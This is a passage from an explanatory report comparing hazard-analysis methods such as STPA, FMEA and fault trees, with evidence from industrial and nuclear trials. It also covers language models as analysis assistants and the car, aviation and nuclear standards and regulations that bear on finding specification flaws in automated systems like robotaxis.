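They reported that every difference in the number of requirements was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equal, was 0.001 for STPA against fault trees, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees. But the published averages and spreads reproduce these values only if the test did not correct for comparing three pairs of methods. The simplest correction multiplies each value by three, giving 0.003, 0.063 and 0.13. Only STPA's lead over fault trees is then significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

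There is stronger evidence that STPA took longer than fault trees (p = 0.002) and FMEA (p = 0.006). The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

Each method produced only three lists, one for each system, so the experiment was small despite its 21 participants. It also counted requirements, not accidents prevented. Nobody checked whether the extra requirements from STPA covered dangerous flaws or repeated obvious precautions.

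### Two incidents at nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods on control systems from nuclear plants. Its researchers discussed the results with advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

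One example was an emergency pump that injects water into a reactor. Steam drives the pump's turbine, and a digital controller regulates the steam by opening or closing a valve. The designers knew that steam could leak into the turbine when nobody had asked for water, so they made the controller close the valve if the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before a signal confirmed that the pump should run.

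Before one test, leaking steam was already turning the turbine at about 700 revolutions per minute, but the operators had no display of its speed. Each time they started the pump, the turbine passed 1,000 revolutions per minute before the signal arrived, so the controller shut off the steam. Apart from the leak, which the designers had expected, everything worked as specified. A rule that protected the turbine had overridden the need to protect the reactor, much as Waymo's yielding rule overrode the duty to wait for a school bus.

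EPRI gave a diagram of the system to Thomas and Blandine Antoine, another researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, without telling them what had happened. Three days later they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the actual cause. The EPRI researchers believed that FMEA and fault trees would not have revealed it. But they did not report giving the diagram to other teams to test this, or say how many wrong suggestions were on the list.

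Another example favoured the older methods. A plant needed several pumps to supply its condenser with cooling water, and their control system had so much redundancy that it seemed well protected. A fault tree showed that losing just two communication modules could stop too many pumps. HAZOP then showed that a fault in the circuit board connecting the modules could disable both. Engineers with decades of FMEA experience had left this fault out of their FMEA. In the actual incident, technicians replacing one failed module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board and disabled the other module.

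EPRI's researchers developed the examples only far enough to demonstrate each method. John Stetkar, a member of the advisory committee, noticed that one table omitted the possibility that a closed valve could open by itself. He also warned that engineers might use the examples as recipes. EPRI's researchers doubted that any single method could be both complete and affordable, and recommended combining several.

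The NRC later tried STPA with its own staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that 59 people attended. The participants analysed three real systems without being told about known flaws that the original teams had overlooked. They found real flaws in all three, even though STPA was new to them. Teams of about four or more got the most consistent results.

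The NRC trial is useful evidence that people outside Leveson's laboratory can learn the method. But Thomas led the investigation, and participants could ask an STPA expert for help. No comparison group analysed the same systems with FMEA or HAZOP, so some of the success may have come from having new people examine the systems and coaching them well. The NRC staff were unsure how much the results depended on the team's competence. Teikari reviewed the methods in 2014 for Finland's VTT research centre and also found experience with STPA very positive, but wanted more independent experience.

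### Where STPA added little

At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, a backup system can pump water into the pool that cools spent fuel. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysed this system with STPA and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. For that model, analysts had used FMEA to identify 40 ways 27 components could fail, and a separate method to identify four operator errors.

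STPA found all 44 and described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model gives a single probability that operators fail to notice they need the system or fail to operate it. The STPA scenarios include more specific mistakes, such as following the wrong procedure and connecting the pump to an empty tank.

Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took. That is understandable, because the system has no automatic control and people open the valves and switch on the pump by hand, so there is little software whose requirements could be wrong. Experts in the nuclear industry found the control diagram the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents and helped people from different disciplines discuss the system.

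*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer, Felderer and Höst, 2019) compared the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system. FMEA found more component failures, STPA found more software errors, and the two found similar numbers of hazards from interactions between components. Each method therefore found some hazards that the other missed, which is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. A company that replaced FMEA with STPA might lose some of its knowledge about how parts break.

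### What the analysis costs

The evidence on whether STPA saves time is mixed. The STPA team at the fertiliser plant needed less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, but the Stuttgart students took 23 per cent longer with STPA than with FMEA. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper, particularly once people have experience with it, but that its cost still needs to be compared with HAZOP's.

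The comparisons disagree partly because they measure different things. The students using STPA took longer than those using FMEA but produced about 10 per cent more requirements per minute. The results also depend on the type of system. FMEA is quick for a few pumps and valves, but the EPRI researchers warned that an FMEA of a large digital system could run to thousands of pages without considering the pair of modules that mattered.

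Training adds to the time STPA requires. Thomas and colleagues mention an 80-hour class for people who want to learn the method thoroughly, and say that becoming an expert also takes work on real projects. Sending five engineers to such a class would take ten working weeks of staff time in total.

### Too many results

A thorough analysis can produce more scenarios than a company can deal with. Koivisto found a large number even for the simple cooling system at Loviisa, and STPA gave no way to rank them. This matters most for a finished system, where changing the design is expensive and engineers probably cannot remove every scenario.

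Analysts can shorten the table of contexts by merging those that need the same response. In EPRI's turbine example, one command had five variables with two or three values each, which gave 108 contexts. Thomas said the table reduced to about seven rows.

Another approach combines STPA with fault trees. Williams and Clark (2019) tried this in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to two steam generators. An ordinary fault tree gave 36 cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that would stop both supplies. Adding unsafe control actions from STPA raised the number to 256.

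This looks like a sevenfold increase in danger, but the numbers have a simpler explanation. They are exactly what would result if each steam generator had 6 possible hardware causes and STPA added 10 unsafe control actions:

- two hardware causes: 6 × 6 = 36
- one hardware cause and one unsafe control action: 2 × 6 × 10 = 120
- two unsafe control actions: 10 × 10 = 100

On this reading, engineers have 20 new events to investigate rather than 220 new problems. The combined analysis also helped set priorities. Eight of the system's 18 digital components did not appear in any cut set, so a security team could concentrate on the other ten for this hazard. Williams and Clark did not estimate probabilities, so the analysis cannot show which of the remaining combinations is most likely.

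Koivisto suggests using risk priority numbers, which Berger and colleagues added to STPA in a 2024 study of another Finnish nuclear plant. This would give a rough ranking, but as in FMEA, a frequent nuisance can outrank a rare fatal accident.

Possible repairs may be easier to rank than scenarios. For the robotaxi beside a school bus, engineers can see without frequency estimates that a rule keeping the car still should take priority over a better predictor, because the rule covers several causes. They would need those estimates to choose between the rule and, for example, better brakes.

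### Why software teams seldom do it

Hazard analysis is routine in aviation and chemical engineering but much less common in ordinary software development. Part of the reason is that traditional methods need a fairly detailed design, according to Leveson, so teams can only start them late. STPA can start earlier, but a team that changes its software every few weeks has to keep updating the analysis. A team that releases software every two weeks and meets for a day each time to review hazards spends a tenth of its working time on those reviews.

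People doing this work also need uninterrupted time to think together. At the NRC, the main practical difficulty was finding times when everyone could attend, and people who missed sessions became confused. Martelaro and colleagues found a similar scheduling difficulty in their interviews.

The benefits are also hard to see, because a team that removes a flaw before release cannot show that it prevented an accident, while the delay is obvious. A company could make the benefits more visible by recording which design changes came from the analysis and later checking how often the situations they were meant to handle occurred.

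### Language models as assistants

Language models could reduce much of this work by drafting the tables of unsafe control actions, suggesting causes for each one and updating the analysis when the design changes. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao, Khastgir and Huang used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and to a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but thought that a well-designed collaboration between it and people could do better than human experts. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

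To judge an assistant, a company needs to know how many real hazards the assistant finds, how many it misses and how many false ones it suggests. Suppose experts know of 50 real causes of a hazard. An assistant suggests 200 causes, including 45 of those 50 and 20 other real ones that the experts had overlooked. It has found 65 real causes, 15 more than the experts, but its other 135 suggestions are wrong or irrelevant. If each suggestion takes five minutes to check, the whole list takes about 17 hours. A robotaxi company should be willing to do that much checking to find 20 new causes of a fatal accident, provided that its reviewers can stay attentive through the whole list.

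Famous accidents are poor tests of whether a language model can find specification flaws. A current model was almost certainly trained on accounts of the 737 MAX and the Uber crash in Tempe, so it may repeat the published flaw instead of finding it through analysis. EPRI could test Thomas and Antoine fairly because they did not know about the turbine incident. A similar test of a language model would need unpublished incidents, or accidents that happened after the model was trained.

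The order of work may matter too. Engineers who start with a model's long and plausible list may stop looking for hazards it left out. If they wrote their own list first and then asked the model for additions, the two would be more independent. The company could also measure the model's contribution by counting the confirmed hazards it added to the engineers' list.

### How little the trials say about learned components

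The case for STPA is strongest for conventional systems with a lot of automation. Its users found known flaws in the fertiliser plant, the emergency pump and all three systems in the NRC trial, which together are at most five different systems. The organisers chose systems with flaws that earlier analyses had missed, so this was not a random sample. Even in a random sample, five successes out of five would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate is at least 55 per cent.

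A convincing comparison would have to be much larger. If analysts found a hidden flaw 60 per cent of the time with STPA and 30 per cent with FMEA, researchers would need about 40 analyses with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large difference. Each of those analyses would have to involve a different flaw.

None of the systems in these comparisons appears to have had a learned component. The results therefore suggest that STPA would help with the rules around a learned component, such as the priority between yielding and waiting for a school bus. They provide almost no evidence of how well analysts can anticipate what a network will fail to recognise. The methods designed for that purpose, such as DeepSTPA, have mostly been tested by their inventors.

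A trial with learned components would also need stricter marking. The organisers would have to decide in advance how specific an answer must be, or every method would appear to succeed. In the braking car, the flaw is that children in fog get confidence scores below the controller's threshold. Writing that the detector may miss a pedestrian should not count as finding that flaw, because almost any analyst will write that.

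In other ways, such a trial would be easier than one at a chemical plant. Researchers could build simulated cars and plant a different flaw in each, for example by removing children from the training pictures, setting a threshold too high or putting two rules in the wrong order. Teams using different methods would analyse the cars without knowing the flaws. The researchers could then make the changes each team recommended, retrain components where necessary and count how many simulated pedestrians the cars still hit.

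## What standards and regulators require

Trials have not established which method finds specification flaws best, and few regulators require a particular one. Regulators' rules still affect how hard companies look for these flaws. Some regulators examine a company's hazard analysis before the system goes into use, while others act only after something has gone wrong.

### Standards for cars

Four standards cover most of the safety work on automated cars.

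| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards that occur although nothing malfunctions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Learned components and their training data |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The overall argument that a vehicle without a human driver is safe |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. The ratings determine how rigorously they must develop the parts involved. Software bugs count as malfunctions, but a controller's decision to ignore a child detected with 40 per cent confidence does not, because the controller is doing what its designers intended.

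ISO 21448 fills that gap, so it is the standard in the table aimed most directly at specification flaws. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to learned components. Developers must work out what the car's safety requires of the component, set requirements for its training data, and argue from evidence that the component meets its safety requirements. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later convert to one or withdraw.

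UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. As the National Academies describe it, the case must cover design decisions, risk assessments and tests, and support every claim with evidence and reasoning. The standard lists many topics, and the company must address each one or explain why it has not. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case. The standard does not set a driving test that the car must pass.

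US federal law does not require robotaxi companies to follow any of these standards. A company that did not search for specification flaws would break no federal rule, although a court might hold that against it after an accident.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the vehicles are on the road. So no federal official had to examine Waymo's August 2025 release before it reached the streets.

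Crash reports also miss hazards that have not yet led to a crash, such as robotaxis passing school buses that are loading students. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its reporting rules with reduced requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

States grant permission to operate. Ahsan and colleagues compared the rules in ten jurisdictions as of January 2026 and sorted most of the jurisdictions into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and reports after deployment. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit or authorisation before operation.

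Regulators can issue a permit without examining the design closely. Texas adopted a brief permit requirement in 2025, with conditions such as carrying a recording device. The state also forbids local governments to regulate driverless vehicles, so Austin could not have banned Waymo's cars from streets around schools at pick-up time.

California has the most detailed programme, but its permit review did not expose a flaw in robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, before an accident in October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes how the car stopped and then carried out a programmed move to the roadside with the pedestrian still underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it was the wrong response in this context. The permit system let the state act quickly, and it suspended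 Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later.

Waymo's safety record is a good argument for letting cars onto the road without federal approval. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. If those miles replaced human driving, an approval process that prevented half of them would have led to about 27 more serious crashes. The argument is weaker for companies without such a record, but the same rules apply to them. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab taxis, already deployed in Austin, because Tesla had not gone through the exemption process that the agency expects for driverless vehicles.

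The US federal government is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an outline that NHTSA gave a UN working group in October 2026. Its possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. Robotaxis have already had trouble with remote assistance and work zones, but the outline is not binding.

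### Type approval and the new UN rules

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles treats their driving systems as too complex to assess by tests alone, so manufacturers must also submit documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users.

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, and monitor it after release. The forum approved two versions because countries belong to different treaties.

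Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the treaty that the United States has joined. Each country decides whether to put the regulation into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" put it into national law.

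UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that use type approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

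Sidley describes the safety case as the centre of the UN rules, which contain no numerical performance limits. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Testing that requirement alone would have missed Waymo's school-bus flaw. But manufacturers must also show that their cars obey traffic law, which should lead an assessor to ask about school buses.

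Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to explain how it finds and chooses its test scenarios, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes the relevant paragraphs. The scenarios must include "nominal" driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. The manufacturer must also set a target for how much of the operational design domain its tests cover, and an assessor can reject the safety case if the coverage is inadequate. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the regulation.

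A car waiting behind a school bus is in nominal driving, because nothing has broken and no crash is imminent. The regulation therefore requires the manufacturer to look for problems in such ordinary situations. No US federal rule requires this. The regulation cannot guarantee that anyone will consider the case where the software classifies the car as blocking the bus. The manufacturer also writes the domain description against which it measures coverage.

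Software updates are another weakness. Under the existing UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved, and apply for an extension of the approval if it does. A manufacturer that saw a change like Waymo's new prediction method as a simple improvement might not ask the authority to review it.

### Aviation, nuclear power and industry

Aircraft manufacturers have to analyse the hazards of each function before certification, and the industry's main development guideline, ARP4754B (2023), includes checking that requirements are correct and complete. This comes close to an explicit duty to look for specification flaws. Such a duty did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees and accepted the company's assumption about pilots. A US law passed in 2020 now requires manufacturers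 to tell the regulator about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover learned components that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act without human oversight. EASA's 2024 guidance had already asked developers to define the operational design domain of each learned component and show that the training data cover it. That would reveal a gap in the data, such as missing examples of children in fog, before approval if the domain description mentions both children and fog.

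The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews safety systems before a plant may use them. Thomas and colleagues report that NRC staff concluded from their trial of STPA that the method would complement existing reviews. The standard review plan gave staff no guidance for checking whether an applicant had found hazards that arise from complex software interactions.

The staff were more cautious about accepting STPA as the main evidence of safety. Nuclear plants traditionally guard against software errors with a backup of a different design. An applicant might argue that it needs no such backup because STPA has identified every significant hazard. The staff said they had no criteria for judging that claim or the competence of the people behind it, and that current verification practice would not be enough without such a backup. The question has become more pressing since 2023, when the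 Commission agreed to consider alternatives to these backups.

In other industries, the general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508. Its second edition dates from 2010, and a third has been in preparation for years. Companies first analyse the hazards, then give each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, a function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Higher levels also require a more independent assessor, up to a separate organisation.

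A company that follows IEC 61508 properly has to look for missing requirements. But the safety integrity level measures how reliably a function works, not whether it is the right function. At Moerdijk, the protection system closed the gas outlet as specified, and a higher integrity level would only have made it do so more reliably.

The standard contains little about AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above, and it provides no way to assess a trained network. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

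Some laws require protective measures directly. Norway, for example, requires oil and gas companies to establish and maintain safety barriers against major accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work for the energy company Equinor, propose assessing AI by its effect on those barriers. They argue that the EU's AI Act defines risk mainly as a threat to social and human values, and that this definition is poorly suited to accidents such as explosions and spills.

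### What a safety case can expose

A safety case begins with a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. The main claim has to be about harm. Khlaaf warns that AI developers often treat a system as safe because it does what they intended, even though what they intended may cause harm.

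A company might keep its robotaxis off certain fast roads in bad weather, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into floodwater. Part of its safety case might look like this invented example.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A. The cars do not drive into deep water on fast roads | Follows from B and C |
| B. When forecasters warn of heavy rain, the cars stay off fast roads that can flood | The restriction worked at all of the last 40 warnings |
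| C. Fast roads flood only after a warning of heavy rain | None |

The evidence for B is modest, since 40 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. C has no evidence and is false, because a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. All the company's records are about rain, so C might have gone unnoticed without the written argument. But B does not imply A without C, so someone who checks the logic has to write C down. Engineers can then see that the cars also need to stop when they detect deep water.

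This works only if the people writing the case want to find such gaps. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. Design changes made years apart, including the addition of mid-air refuelling, had created the danger.

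The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared by the manufacturer BAE Systems, that should have identified this danger but did not. It left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption and treat its own safety case as a formality.

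The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. A company could also pay a separate team to look for flaws in the safety argument and give that team the authority to delay a release.

### Should regulators prescribe a method?

If regulators require a fixed process, an auditor can check that a company has followed every step, and companies know what to expect. But completing the steps may be weak evidence of safety. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, covers the management system and not the product. Surve and colleagues applied the standard to an invented fleet of automated vehicles and found that 89.9 per cent of the audit entries conformed. Only 34.3 per cent of the conforming entries also reached their "high assurance" category, which takes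 into account how well a practice works and how dangerous its failure would be. The researchers also invented the scoring rules, so the figures illustrate the gap but do not measure it in real companies.

A prescribed method can also become outdated. If a regulator had made FMEA and fault trees compulsory in 1990, companies would have concentrated on component failures just as systems were coming to rely more on software. Making STPA compulsory now for systems with learned components would be premature, because there is little evidence on its use with them.

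Regulators can instead set a goal, such as no unreasonable risk, and let the company show how it meets that goal. The UN rules mostly do this. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them said that they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests. Companies can then choose a method that suits their system. But the regulator depends on the company's own analysis, which will not include hazards the company has missed.

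US law makes a goal of this kind hard to adopt because, as Sidley notes, federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA could more easily require a test of whether a car stays stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. Anyone could repeat the test and agree on the result. It would catch this known flaw in any company's cars, but not flaws that nobody has thought of yet.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, takes a workable middle position by naming FMEA, fault trees and STPA as possible bases for the safety analysis and allowing any similar method. Regulators could go further by prescribing what the analysis must produce. For a robotaxi, that might be a list of the assumptions its safety depends on, a list of the conflicts between its driving rules and the decision made on each, and the results of feeding false predictions to the planner.

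Regulators could also do a sample of the analysis themselves. For example, a regulator's team could independently list the ways a robotaxi might pass a loading school bus and see how many are missing from the company's analysis. This check works whatever method the company used, but it needs people who can do the analysis well. After 11 training sessions, the NRC's staff still thought they needed practice on a real project before they could review an applicant's STPA.
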